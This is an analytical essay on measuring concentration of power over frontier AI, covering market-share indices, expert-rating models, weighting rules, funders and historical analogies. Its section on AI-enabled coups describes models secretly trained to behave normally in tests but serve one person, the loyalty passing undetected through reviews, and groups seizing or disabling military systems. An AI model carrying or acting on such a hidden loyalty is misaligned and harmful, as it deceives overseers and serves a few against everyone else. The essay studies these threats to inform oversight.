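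For more than twenty years, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and judged whether it was safe. In 1974, Congress passed a law giving the two jobs to separate agencies. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, uses the early nuclear weapons complex to argue that technical experts cannot be left to police themselves. The Commission's history supports that view and suggests that public ownership does not remove the need for outside oversight.

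### Path dependence and critical junctures

Early choices can have effects long after the reasons for them are gone. Social scientists call a process path-dependent if each step in one direction makes the next step in that direction more likely. The political scientist Paul Pierson explained the idea in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) using an urn that holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, then repeats this many times.

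The share of red balls eventually settles, but at the start every final share is equally likely. If the first ball drawn is red, the red share jumps from 50% to 67%. If the urn has reached 50 balls of each colour, drawing a red one raises the share by only half a percentage point. Early events therefore affect the result most, and they happen when nobody can predict it.

The US Navy chose nuclear reactors cooled by ordinary water for its submarines. Robin Cowan argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) that this gave the design a lead in experience that other designs could not overcome, even though some of those might have produced cheaper electricity in the long run. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that markets often stay with a worse design, because anyone who knows of a better one can profit by switching to it. Their objection is weaker when the state has chosen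 the design and paid to develop it.

A critical juncture is a short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect what follows. In *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), Giovanni Capoccia and R. Daniel Kelemen suggest comparing the length of the period with how long its effects last. AT&T's serious talks with the government took about three years, from 1953 to 1956, and the settlement kept the company out of other industries for 28 years, about nine times as long.

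Nobody can calculate that ratio for AI yet, but an assessor can look for arrangements that will soon become hard to undo. These include long contracts for compute, share classes that fix who controls a company, and rules for government access that officials are still writing. The assessor should record when each one takes effect and how hard it would be to reverse one year and five years later.

Acting early also has a drawback because, as David Collingridge pointed out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows what harm it will do. In *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025), the Internet Governance Project objects to "anticipatory governance" of AI for related reasons, and prefers rules for particular uses to rules for advanced models. The Standard Oil case somewhat supports this view, because rivals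 were already reducing the company's market share when the court acted. The East India Company is evidence against waiting, since 85 years passed between Parliament's first serious attempt to control it and the end of its rule.

### Analogies that suit a conclusion

Four cases are too few to separate the effects of many causes. Five yes-or-no questions have 32 possible combinations of answers, and four cases can cover at most four of them. The four cases are also not independent, because AT&T managed Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, for the Atomic Energy Commission from 1949.

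People can also choose a historical case because it supports a conclusion they already hold. Dalrymple uses the East India Company to argue that states can and should master large corporations, while the Cato Institute uses Standard Oil to argue for leaving them alone. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) shows how the choice of analogy affects which policies seem appropriate. If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor, nuclear technology is a useful model and supports international control. If AI poses little risk, the light rules of the early internet may be enough. If it is dangerous but easy to obtain, genetic engineering is a closer match. The right analogy therefore depends on facts about AI that historical research cannot establish.

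Numbers can make a loose analogy look exact. Dalrymple compares Nvidia's market value of more than $5 trillion with Germany's gross domestic product. But market value is a price for all the company's future profits, while gross domestic product measures one year's output. Nvidia's annual revenue, which is far smaller, would be a fairer comparison. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May advised officials to list the likenesses and differences before relying on any precedent.

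The most serious difference from past cases is that AI might let a company hold power with the cooperation of fewer people. The East India Company's head office had as few as 35 staff for much of the eighteenth century, but by 1803 the Company needed an army of about 200,000 men. Its rule collapsed when many of its soldiers refused to obey in 1857. Mukunda notes that no AI company has such an army, and that the use of drones in Ukraine suggests it might not need one. If so, mass disobedience might not check an AI company's power as it did the East India Company's.

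The telephone industry offers a small precedent for automation taking away much of workers' power to stop a service. Stephen Norwood's *Labor's Flaming Youth* (1990) recounts how telephone operators across New England went on strike in 1919, stopped most of the region's service and won a pay rise within a week. In 1983 some 675,000 Bell System employees, many times the number of strikers in 1919, struck for three weeks, but customers could still dial most of their calls because machines connected them.

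This difference weakens some comparisons more than others. Courts and competitors, rather than disobedient staff, broke up Standard Oil and AT&T. Those cases remain useful as long as courts can enforce orders against an AI company and rivals can get the chips they need.

### RAND's workshop on history and AI

*Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day experiment to find out whether history helps people think about AI. RAND, an American policy research organisation, and the Long Run Institute ran it as a workshop in Washington on 12 June 2024. The 12 participants included business leaders, technologists, government staff and two former members of Congress. Most already had some connection with one of the organisers.

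The workshop used backcasting, in which people start from a future they would like and work out how the world could reach it. One group received a scenario for 2045 in which AI helps billions of people take part in direct democracy. The other received a more centralised one in which people with AI enhancements live happily alongside people without them. Each group spent the morning explaining how its future had come about.

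In the morning, the groups mostly criticised the scenarios and described familiar routes to them. Over lunch, historians presented three case studies from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, about workers replaced by machines, investment booms and crashes, and the monopolies of Standard Oil's era. The groups then revised their stories. One discussed how to rebuild institutions designed for the twentieth century, and the other turned to regulation and investment.

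Many participants expected AI to concentrate economic power as the old trusts did. Some thought that AI services might become essential utilities, with rules to keep them affordable and open to everyone. They also worried that governments lacked the expertise to regulate the industry, and that relying on private research funding could concentrate power further.

Lempert and colleagues think the case studies widened the discussion, but they did not formally evaluate this. The afternoon discussion might have been different even without the case studies, because participants had already spent the morning on their objections to the scenarios. The choice of cases may also have affected what people discussed, since participants who had just heard about monopolies were likely to talk about them.

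Lempert and colleagues suggest running several workshops in which only some participants receive the historical material, with surveys before and after. That would show whether the material changes what participants discuss. To learn whether it improves their judgement, the organisers would also have to ask both groups for dated predictions, such as how many companies will be training frontier models in 2030, and check later which group came closer.

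## Combining the indicators into one assessment

These methods give results in different units. The HHI goes up to 10,000, a voting power index ranges from 0 to 1, dependence is measured in months of lost supply, and historical comparisons are described in words. Anyone asking about the concentration of power over frontier AI will probably want one answer. An assessor can combine the results into a composite index, present them side by side, or write a judgement based on them, and this choice can change which actor looks most powerful.

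### Choosing the indicators

A good indicator measures a stated kind of power, is observable, changes when that power changes and is hard to game. Each test rules out some figures that otherwise look useful.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calculates an HHI from the strength of business ties between 740 companies in computing and hardware. The result is 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to an effective number of 18.4. But if Nvidia has 83% of AI chip sales, an HHI based on sales must be at least 0.69, and the effective number cannot exceed 1.5. These results can both be correct because business ties and sales are different measures. Reading 18.4 as the number of chip suppliers available to a laboratory would greatly overstate its choice.

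*PowerBench* (2026) measures how much help language models give users who want to shift power, and whether that help depends on who asks. The results are useful evidence of what a would-be autocrat could get from a chatbot, but they are also easy to misread as a measure of how few people hold power now.

The number of people whose cooperation is needed reflects an important kind of power, but outsiders often can't observe it because they rarely know how many engineers could change a model without anyone else's approval. The total number of staff is easier to find but measures something else, so it is better to leave the entry blank than to use that number instead.

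Voting indices fail the third test when AI takes over human work, because they don't change even if a chief executive now needs cooperation from far fewer people.

Companies have more reason to game an indicator once regulators start using it. *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) mentions the number of press releases as an imperfect measure of an actor's ability to set the political agenda, and defends such proxies as better than nothing for intangible concepts. But a company could double this number by splitting each release in two.

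### The AI Power Disparity Index

Kim and her co-authors have the most detailed plan for a composite index of power over AI. They start with four groups of actors: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. Because they treat power as a relation, they would assess each group's power over each of the others, which makes 12 relations. They propose describing each relation with a vector, or list, of six entries: Dahl's four and the costs to each side. The table shows these entries for the June 2026 export order.

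| Entry | What it records about A's power over B | The Commerce Department's power over Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | Resources A can draw on | Legal authority over exports |
| Means | How A uses them | A letter barring foreign nationals from two models |
| Scope | Which of B's actions A can affect | Offering those two models |
| Degree | How far A changes the probability of each action | Close to 1 |
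| Cost to A | What A gives up to influence B | Political capital, and the risk of losing in court |
| Cost to B | What B gives up | Lost sales if it obeyed, penalties if it refused |

The idea of adding costs owes much to the economist John Harsanyi. The last entry needs a more precise definition, because the paper's text defines it as B's cost of complying, while the caption to its diagram defines it as B's cost of refusing. A high cost of refusing gives A more power, but a high cost of complying may give A less, so two teams working from the same plan could score the same relation in opposite directions.

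Kim and colleagues leave the choice of actors, indicators and data to a Delphi process, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and receive a summary of everyone's answers after each. In the opening round, the experts would judge whether the index makes sense at all. In later rounds, they would settle the indicators, data sources and treatment of missing data, continuing until their answers stopped changing. The organisers would recruit from all four groups, first through their own contacts and then through open calls, to avoid a panel of people who think as they do. Anonymity should help because people in meetings tend to defer to the most prestigious or forceful participants.

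The finished index would have a profile of each actor, a set of numbers for each pair of actors and a written report. The goal is not to make every actor equal, because governments, for example, should arguably have more power over regulation than companies do.

The paper designs an index but reports no scores, and no scored edition appears to have followed by December 2026. Kim and her co-authors conclude that the technology sector is gaining power over the other groups, but they infer this from general trends such as rising private investment.

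The four groups are also too broad for measuring concentration at the frontier. If ten AI companies merged into one, power within the technology sector would be far more concentrated, even if the sector's power over government hardly changed, as might happen. Kim and her co-authors accept that the groups are not monolithic, and suggest that the index could list ten technology companies separately. The index would then have 13 actors, 156 relations and 936 entries, and many of the entries would depend on private information.

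*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) divides society into people, the state, enterprises and certain advanced AI systems, and divides power into economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical kinds. It is a framework for thinking about governance and doesn't assign scores. If an assessor used it to calculate concentration, a model that reliably followed its developer's instructions would count as a separate holder of power. The calculation would then split one company's power between two actors and understate concentration.

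### Ten steps to an index

The standard guide is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written jointly with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It sets out ten steps, of which Kim and her co-authors concentrate on the first:

1. Define what the index should measure and divide it into parts.
2. Choose data for each part and record their weaknesses.
3. Estimate missing values, and state how reliable the estimates are.
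4. Check which indicators rise and fall together.
5. Convert the indicators to a common scale.
6. Choose weights and a rule for combining the scores.
7. Vary the earlier choices to see how far the results move.
8. Return to the data to find out which indicators drive each result.
9. Compare the index with other measures.
10. Present the results clearly and accurately.

The Handbook advises builders to start with what they want to measure rather than the data they happen to have. This is hard for AI, because there are good estimates of chips but almost no data on who can refuse an order.

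Converting to a common scale looks like a technicality but can change the result a good deal. A common method gives the lowest actor 0 and the highest 1:

score = (value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

The lowest-to-highest method gives the developer with the least compute a score of 0 and the one with the most a score of 1. Applied to Epoch AI's estimates for five frontier developers in December 2025, it gives OpenAI 1, Anthropic 0.51 and SpaceXAI 0, although SpaceXAI had more than a third as much compute as OpenAI. Dividing each developer's compute by OpenAI's gives 1, 0.68 and 0.35. Lowest-to-highest scores also depend on which developers are included. Adding a small developer with 100,000 H100 equivalents would raise SpaceXAI's score from 0 to 0.31 and Anthropic's from 0.51 to 0.66, even if neither company's compute changed.

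### When experts disagree

Some indicators, such as how far a board can restrain its chief executive, have to rest on judgement. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) has long dealt with a similar problem by having around five experts independently rate each country in each year on questions such as whether people are free from political killings. The answers run from 0 (the state systematically kills its opponents) to 4 (political killings do not occur).

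The options in between use words like "somewhat" and "mostly", which people interpret differently. As Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026) write in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, "Mary's 'somewhat' may be Bob's 'mostly.'" Averaging the ratings can therefore rank cases in the wrong order. Suppose the chief executive's true personal control is 0.7 at laboratory X and 0.5 at laboratory Y. The two experts on X give a 3 only when control is above 0.8, so both choose 2. The two experts on Y give a 3 when control is above 0.4, so both choose 3. Y gets the higher average, although the chief executive at X has more control.

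V-Dem's model assumes that each expert perceives the true value with some error and then applies personal thresholds to it:

P(rating = k) = F((τₖ − z) ÷ σ) − F((τₖ₋₁ − z) ÷ σ)

Here z is the true value, τₖ₋₁ and τₖ are the expert's lower and upper thresholds for the rating k, and σ is the size of that expert's typical error. F gives the probability that a random error, measured in units of σ, falls below a given value. The model estimates the true values, thresholds and error sizes together from the ratings, and gives more weight to experts who seem to make smaller errors.

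A low rating might come from a strict expert or a bad government, and the model can separate the two only if experts on different countries also rate some of the same cases. Some V-Dem experts therefore rate a second country over a long period, and others rate several countries for a single year. Since 2016 the project has also asked experts to rate short descriptions of imaginary countries. An AI project could likewise ask all its experts to rate an invented laboratory whose chief executive can replace the directors but needs two engineers to approve a release.

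The model gives a central value and a range for each estimate. For example, when the Dutch scores for political killings are plain averages, the ranges are so wide that the years of Nazi occupation overlap with all the others, but the model places those years clearly lower. When two ranges do not overlap, V-Dem is confident that the difference is not due to measurement error. When they do overlap, the two cases may still differ, but the ratings are not precise enough to establish a difference with the same confidence.

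If no expert changes a rating for twenty years, Pemstein and colleagues count the period as one observation, because the experts probably judged it as a whole. Counting it as twenty would make the experts look far more reliable than the evidence supports. Counting each monthly rating of a laboratory separately would have the same effect if its board had not changed.

The method would be harder to apply to frontier AI because there are only a few laboratories, and few outsiders know any of them well. The model can correct for strictness and random error but not for a mistake that all the experts share. If five experts relied on the same misleading briefing from a company, they would agree closely and the range would be narrow.

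### Adding up different kinds of power

Suppose actor P scores 0.9 for economic power, 0.1 for political, 0.1 for military and 0.9 for ideological, while actor Q scores 0.45 for each. P might be a very rich AI company whose models advise millions of people, and Q a middle-sized state. The usual arithmetic mean puts P first:

(0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.9) ÷ 4 = 0.50, against 0.45 for Q

The geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, puts Q first:

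⁴√(0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.30, against 0.45 for Q

The two rules make different assumptions about whether one kind of power can make up for another. With the arithmetic mean, an extra 0.1 of economic power always makes up for losing 0.1 of military power, even if that leaves the actor with no military power. With the geometric mean, an actor that halves one score has to double another to keep the same total, so a very low score is hard to offset and a score of zero can't be offset at all. AI developers have no armed forces, so a geometric index of these four kinds of power would wrongly give every one of them a total of zero.

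The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* recommends considering whether a high score on one indicator should be able to offset a low score on another. For frontier AI, the answer depends on which decision is being assessed. Training a leading model takes compute, money and skilled staff, and money is little use if nobody will sell the chips. The geometric mean or the lowest score is therefore a reasonable guide to who can train one. But one strong power may be enough to stop a release. The Commerce Department did not need chips or popularity to do this in June 2026. For decisions of this kind, the highest relevant score is the better guide.

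| Rule | P | Q | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.50 | 0.45 | Actors can exchange one kind of power for another at a steady rate |
| Geometric mean | 0.30 | 0.45 | An actor needs some of every kind, and a shortage is hard to offset |
| Lowest score | 0.10 | 0.45 | The scarcest kind sets the limit |
| Highest score | 0.90 | 0.45 | Any one kind is enough |

The arithmetic mean is the most common rule for combining indicators, but it is probably the hardest to justify here, because it lets a high score on one indicator offset a low score on another at a fixed rate. The East India Company turned taxes into soldiers and wealth into influence in Parliament, but the rate of exchange was not fixed.

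Another approach ranks the actors on each indicator and awards points for each place. This avoids comparing the scores themselves, but removing one actor can change the order of the others. The OECD Handbook gives an example in which seven indicators rank four countries. Country *a* wins with 13 points, ahead of *b* with 12, *c* with 11 and *d* with 6. When *d* is removed and the points are recalculated, *c* wins with 8 points and *a* comes last with 6. An assessor ranking AI companies this way could change the winner by leaving out a minor laboratory.

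### One number, a dashboard or a written judgement

The political scientist David Baldwin objected to measuring an actor's power with a single number. Economists can use money to compare a ship with a haircut, but politics has no common unit for comparing the power to ban a model with the power to persuade its users. A single total would also combine the kinds of relations that Dahl thought nobody could compare without an arbitrary rule. Kim and her co-authors accept much of this argument, so they propose a vector for each pair, though they leave open the possibility of adding the vectors up.

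Supporters of indices reply that readers will summarise the indicators anyway. A minister who gets forty figures will remember two or three, and an index at least has published weights. *AI amplified democratic backsliding an exploration*, which proposes an index of how AI affects democracy, says indices are useful mainly for making citizens and organisations aware of a problem. Raising awareness is a fair reason to publish an index, but it doesn't show that the index measures power.

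A profile with a short summary meets most of Baldwin's objection and is still readable. The profile reports each kind of power separately, and the summary identifies the entries that matter for the decision at hand. Abeltino and colleagues give another reason to keep the entries separate: a concentration index cannot measure an actor's position in a network or the coalitions it could join, so averaging it with measures that can would hide what each contributes.

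| Form | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Composite index | Following the same actors over many years | Weights can decide the result |
| Dashboard of separate indicators | Showing where measures disagree | Readers choose their own weights, often without noticing |
| Written judgement with stated confidence | Answering a question about one decision | Depends heavily on the writer |

The written judgement is the most useful of these for frontier AI today, provided the assessor attaches the dashboard. Much of the important evidence is legal or concerns the order of events, and cannot be scored on a scale. An assessor might write that they are 85% confident the US government could make an American developer withdraw a new model within a week, because it did so in June 2026. The assessor should add what would change this estimate, such as a court ruling that remote use of a model is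 not an export.

A stated probability also lets readers check the assessor's record, which words such as "significant" or "dominant" don't. If an assessor makes 20 predictions with 85% confidence, about 17 should come true. If only 11 do, readers should trust the next one less.

### Testing how fragile the result is

Anyone who does publish an index should test how easily its ranking could change. The OECD Handbook ranks 23 countries on the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, which combines eight indicators, using several weighting methods. Finland comes first under all five methods shown, while Norway ranges from fifth to sixteenth. The conclusion that Finland leads is therefore sound, but Norway's rank depends heavily on the weights.

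The Handbook describes all weights as value judgements, and that includes equal weights. One way to set weights is to give each expert 100 points to divide among the indicators. The Handbook warns that this becomes too demanding with more than about ten or twelve indicators, and that experts may weight indicators by how urgent they consider the problem instead of by how much the indicator matters to the concept.

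The ranking of P and Q depends on which mean is used to combine the indicators. With the arithmetic mean, P leads if economic and ideological power together get more than 44% of the weight. With the geometric mean, they need more than 68%. If every combined weight between 30% and 70% is equally plausible, P leads in 66% of cases under the arithmetic mean but only 4% under the geometric mean.

Double counting has a similar effect to extra weight. Suppose an assessor measures economic power by the number of chips a company owns, then adds the electricity its data centres use as a separate indicator. The second figure adds almost no new information, because the chips use that electricity. But P would now have three scores of 0.9 and two of 0.1, and its arithmetic mean would rise from 0.50 to 0.58.

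Two indicators can be strongly correlated without measuring the same thing. The Handbook cites a correlation of 0.88 between the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website, and leaves open whether to reduce their weight. Chip ownership and access to ministers might be just as closely correlated among technology companies, yet a company could lose one and keep the other. Statistics can identify pairs that might measure the same thing, but the assessor has to judge each pair by asking what each indicator would let an actor do.

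Changing how a market is defined can reverse the trend in measured concentration. Akimitsu cites research which found that concentration in American product markets rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally. Anyone building an index of AI concentration should calculate it separately for laboratories, owners and states to see whether the trend changes.

### Missing data and interested experts

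Companies decide much of what outsiders can know about them, and they have the most reason to withhold information about arrangements that give someone unusual power. Values are therefore not missing at random, and filling them in with an average may hide the concentration of power that the assessor is trying to measure.

Suppose P's score for ideological power is unknown. Filling the gap with the average of its other three scores would put P's total at 0.37, well behind Q. But the missing score could be anything from 0 to 1, so the total could be anything from 0.28 to 0.53. P overtakes Q if the missing score is above 0.7. Reporting that threshold is more useful than reporting an estimate, because investigators would then know what they need to find.

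For yes-or-no indicators, an assessor can report two scores, one that counts unknown answers as no and one that leaves them out. If a laboratory publishes evidence on six of ten safeguards, and the evidence shows it has four of them, it scores 40% on the first and 67% on the second. The gap between the scores shows how much the laboratory has kept private. *Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes an index of how far the people affected by AI can shape it, and reports how much evidence was available alongside its pilot scores. That index covers participation in governance rather than concentration, but an index of power could also report the available evidence with its scores.

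Experts may also have an interest in the result. The people who know most about a laboratory usually work there, used to work there or take its money. Kim and her co-authors have good reason to want industry and government on their panel. Anonymity can keep participants from being swayed by one another's status, but it doesn't remove their employers' interests. An employee could sincerely argue for indicators that happen to make the company look less powerful.

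An assessor can limit this problem by barring experts from rating their own employers or funders and by publishing results separately for each affiliation. If four company employees rate the industry's power over regulators at 0.3 and eight other experts rate it at 0.6, the average is 0.5, which neither group believes. The disagreement between the groups is a more important finding than that average.

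MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* shows that a large Delphi study on AI is feasible. It surveyed 272 experts from universities, companies, governments and AI safety institutes about 24 risks, and they placed the centralisation of power among the five most severe. The study defined that risk to include an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so even complete agreement would not show how few people hold power. The experts also estimated harm over the next five years, whereas an index would need their assessment of the present.

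### Who is building the monitoring

Philanthropists provide most of the money for this work, and the amounts are small compared with the size of the industry they want to monitor. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed on 2 July 2026, listed "situation monitoring" as one of twelve priority areas. Longview wanted projects to track the use of AI in critical government functions, changes in developers' internal policies, and changes in the relations between governments and frontier developers, especially secret agreements or pressure. It expected typical grants to be $100,000 to $2 million a year for 6 to 18 months.

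Longview's list is closer to a written judgement than to an index. Longview asks for independent investigators and lawyers because important developments may be secret or hard to distinguish from noise. This approach fits the events of 2026 better than a yearly score, since an index published every January could have missed the June order.

The Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* describes a programme of up to $4 million that funded 13 projects. CalMatters and The Markup, two American news organisations, are to build datasets on who influences AI development and to track AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions. Formation Research is to forecast the probability of "lock-in", in which power structures become fixed for a long time.

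One of the 13 grants gave $157,565 to a project led by Keir Reid to build an index of how AI enables power concentration under every type of government, including mature democracies (Future of Life Institute, *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative*, 2025). That scope is sensible, since a measure designed only for dictatorships might have ignored the American order. But the project is about what AI does to governments, so its index could stay low while a few companies gained control over the most capable models.

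The Future of Life Institute's call for proposals stated that AI development was already on course to concentrate power disastrously. A team that depends on a funder with this view may find it awkward to report that concentration fell. The team could protect itself by publishing its indicators, weights and combining rule before it collects the data, and by letting a critic of the funder rerun the calculations.

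## Which risks each method brings into view

Each method measures one way a few people can hold power, so an assessor who uses only one will tend to find only the dangers it can measure. For example, an assessor would have no warning of a coup from an index that tracked lobbying, and would not detect a cartel by counting the people who can stop a release.

| Method | Risk it flags | Risk it misses | Typical false alarm |
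|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | High prices, exclusion of rivals | One official or owner who can direct several equal companies | A leading company whose customers can easily switch |
| Internal control | A chief executive whom nobody can dismiss | AI replacing staff who could have refused an order | A founder with most of the votes whom courts and regulators still restrain |
| Decisions | Capture of regulators | Issues that never come up, and plans that nobody has yet carried out | A lucky company that officials already agreed with |
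| Ties | Collusion, conflicts of interest | Secret contracts, and models with hidden loyalties | Investors or former colleagues who act independently |
| Dependence | Coercion by threatening to cut off supply | People losing influence because nobody needs their work | A sole supplier that would ruin itself by stopping |
| History | Conversion of one kind of power into another, and entrenchment | Dangers with no precedent, such as an army that cannot refuse | A dramatic analogy whose conditions do not hold for AI |

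The gap in the dependence row exists partly because assessors usually list companies and states as suppliers and leave out citizens, who supply labour, taxes and obedience. Including citizens would show how much a government or company still depends on them.

### Five equal laboratories and one official

If five laboratories each have 20% of the market, the HHI is 2,000. That is slightly above the American threshold for a highly concentrated market, but it is the lowest score five companies can have, and most economists would expect five equal rivals to give customers a real choice. The HHI would still be 2,000 if one official could tell all five what their models must refuse to do, because the index is calculated only from market shares.

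Five laboratories with equal market shares have an HHI of 2,000 whether they decide independently or must all obey one official, but the risk to users differs. Users could escape a harmful change, such as training models to steer them away from criticism of the government, if even one laboratory refused to make it. If each laboratory independently had a 10% chance of making the change, the chance that all five would make it would be 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If the official had a 10% chance of ordering it and the laboratories had to obey, the chance would be 10%, ten thousand times higher.

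In the reverse case, one laboratory has 80% of the market and four others have 5% each, for an HHI of 6,500. Its chief executive has the same 10% chance of ordering the change, but an independent board and the courts would each stop it four times out of five. If the board and the courts fail independently, the chance that the change goes ahead is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.4%. That is 25 times lower than in the other market, even though the HHI is much higher.

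These probabilities are invented, and the last result assumes that the board and the courts fail for unrelated reasons. If a national emergency caused both to fail together, the chance would rise to 2%. Being easy to replace would be a further safeguard, but a company with an 80% share is hard to replace. Customers could leave one at a time, but the four small rivals would need five times their present capacity to serve everyone.

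The US government's power in June 2026 only partly resembled the official's. The Commerce Department gave an order to one laboratory, and another then agreed to a request. Nobody has tested whether the government could direct every American developer at once.

### High prices and excluded rivals

In the standard economic argument, a company with a large market share can raise prices or refuse to supply if customers have no good alternative and newcomers cannot compete. A large share does little harm when customers can switch or newcomers can compete. The recent growth in the number of developers and the fall in prices suggest that this has often been the case for AI models, though less so for the chips that run them.

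Prices are also a late indicator, because a developer could keep its best model for its own use while cutting the price of older ones. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, notes that companies already use some models internally without releasing them. Access to the best models could become very limited if they grow more dangerous or competition weakens. The delay between a model's first internal use and its general release would therefore probably lengthen before prices rose. Exclusive contracts for compute would be another early sign. Since safety testing also delays releases, an assessor should check how much of the delay it explains.

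### Capture of regulators

A company has captured a regulator when the agency serves the company's interests instead of the public's. Showing this means establishing that the company wants a rule the public would not choose, that it has money, expertise or jobs to offer, and that officials decided differently than they would have without its influence. The last of these is the hardest to establish, for the same reasons that Dahl's *M* is hard to estimate.

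*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites the tobacco industry as an example of economic power influencing both government policy and public attitudes. Historians can describe the industry's campaign in detail largely because lawsuits forced the companies to release internal documents, and no comparable archive exists for AI companies.

The earliest signs are likely to appear in draft rules rather than votes. An agency might copy a company's wording into a proposed rule, add an exemption that fits only one developer, or accept a developer's test results instead of running its own tests.

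### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined how a small group could use AI to seize a state in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Anyone who seizes power today needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse.
2. AI systems take over much of their work.
3. A small group gains control of those systems.
4. The group uses them to seize power before anyone can stop it.

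Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways to reach the third step. Military AI could be openly loyal to a head of state instead of to the law, or secretly loyal to one person. Or a few people could have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at planning, weapons design or hacking. 80,000 Hours points out that a group with a large enough lead in hacking could also take over or disable many military systems at once.

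To create a secret loyalty, someone inside a laboratory would have to train a model to behave normally in tests but serve that person when it mattered. Because laboratories use models to help build later ones, the loyalty could pass to systems that an army buys years afterwards. It would have to go undetected in every review along the way, and its chance of doing so depends more on the number of independent reviewers than on the number of reviews. If five reviewers worked independently and each had a 50% chance of finding it, they would all miss it about 3% of the time. If all five ran the same test, they could all miss it 50% of the time.

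Buying from several developers has mixed effects on this risk. If an army has seven suppliers, a plotter has seven places to plant a loyalty, but each supplier's models would control only part of the force.

The number of people whose cooperation is needed to seize power would probably fall well before a coup. Other early indicators are how many people can alter a model's training without a second person's approval, what share of armed systems run on one developer's models, and whom those systems must obey under the rules. Market shares and voting indices might not change until the coup was over.

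The second step is the weakest, because nobody knows how far armies and ministries can do without people. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, argues that even artificial general intelligence would not make a truly "post-human bureaucracy" possible. They see language models, like markets and bureaucracies, as a way of reorganising relations among people. If they are right, a dictator would still need many human officials.

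Seizing a state may take fewer people than running one. A few battalions have sometimes taken power by persuading other forces not to intervene. Coups have almost never happened in mature democracies, but that record is less reassuring if machines replace soldiers who can refuse orders. A successful coup would not by itself amount to extreme power concentration, since even the most powerful government does not control the rest of the world.

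### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose power without any plot. Kulveit and colleagues argue this in six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states now serve human interests fairly well, though not automatically.
2. They do so because people vote and choose what to buy, and because these systems need human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
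4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Problems in one system spread to the others, for example when a company uses its growing wealth to change the law.
6. People eventually become unable to command resources or influence outcomes.

Their main evidence that people have more influence over rulers who need them is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue. Its rulers depend less on taxpayers and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. A country that lived on taxes from AI companies might develop in the same way.

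Suppose a government raises $60 billion a year from taxes on wages and $40 billion from taxes on profits. AI then increases profits so much that the tax on them raises $240 billion, while wages and the tax on them stay the same. Workers are no poorer, but taxes on their wages have fallen from 60% to 20% of the government's revenue. An assessor who tracked only workers' incomes would miss this change.

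Kulveit and colleagues argue that having the state share out the profits would shift the problem without solving it. People would depend on the government for their income at a time when the government no longer depended on them for its own.

Proposed indicators include AI's share of gross domestic product (counted separately from labour and capital), the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. Another is the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand the law, but this is a weaker indicator because laws became long and complicated well before AI. The source of tax revenue and the share of decisions that AI makes should change before household incomes do.

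Measures of concentration could entirely miss a shift of power from people to AI systems, because it might happen without any small group of people gaining power. For example, twenty equal companies could each hand over their decisions to AI systems while the HHI stayed at 500.

The weakest part of the argument is the move from the fifth claim to the sixth, because people may fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it. He expects people to organise, governments to take different paths, and some trends to reverse. He also thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause social upheaval before the technology arrives, as a rumour can start a run on a healthy bank.

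Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to weaken the opposition. The broad opposition to the ban on state AI laws offers a little support for Jedlička's view. But those opponents still had votes, money and work that others needed, which people would lose in the gradual scenario. The timing of resistance may therefore matter more than whether it happens.

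### Entrenchment

Each of these routes becomes much worse if nobody can undo the result. Stead and Hobbs list five ways the result could become irreversible, and each removes something that has ended concentrations of power in the past.

| Mechanism | What it removes | What to watch first |
|---|---|---|
| Unitary leadership | Generals, officials or directors who could depose a leader | Required cooperators for one important decision |
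| Human redundancy | Strikes, and soldiers who refuse orders | How much of a service could run without its staff |
| Entrenched superiority | Rivals who catch up | Time the second-best developer or state needs to match the best |
| Values lock-in | Change when leaders die or opinions shift | Who can revise the values that AI systems follow |
| Technological dependency | Alternatives that people could turn to | Time needed to replace the system |

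The argument for entrenchment depends on closing off nearly all the ways a ruler can lose power, so one that remains open is enough to defeat it. A ruler with a loyal robot army could still lose a war to a foreign rival. 80,000 Hours points out that a power that dominated the world would have no such rival, and that AI systems could carry on a ruler's values after the ruler's death.

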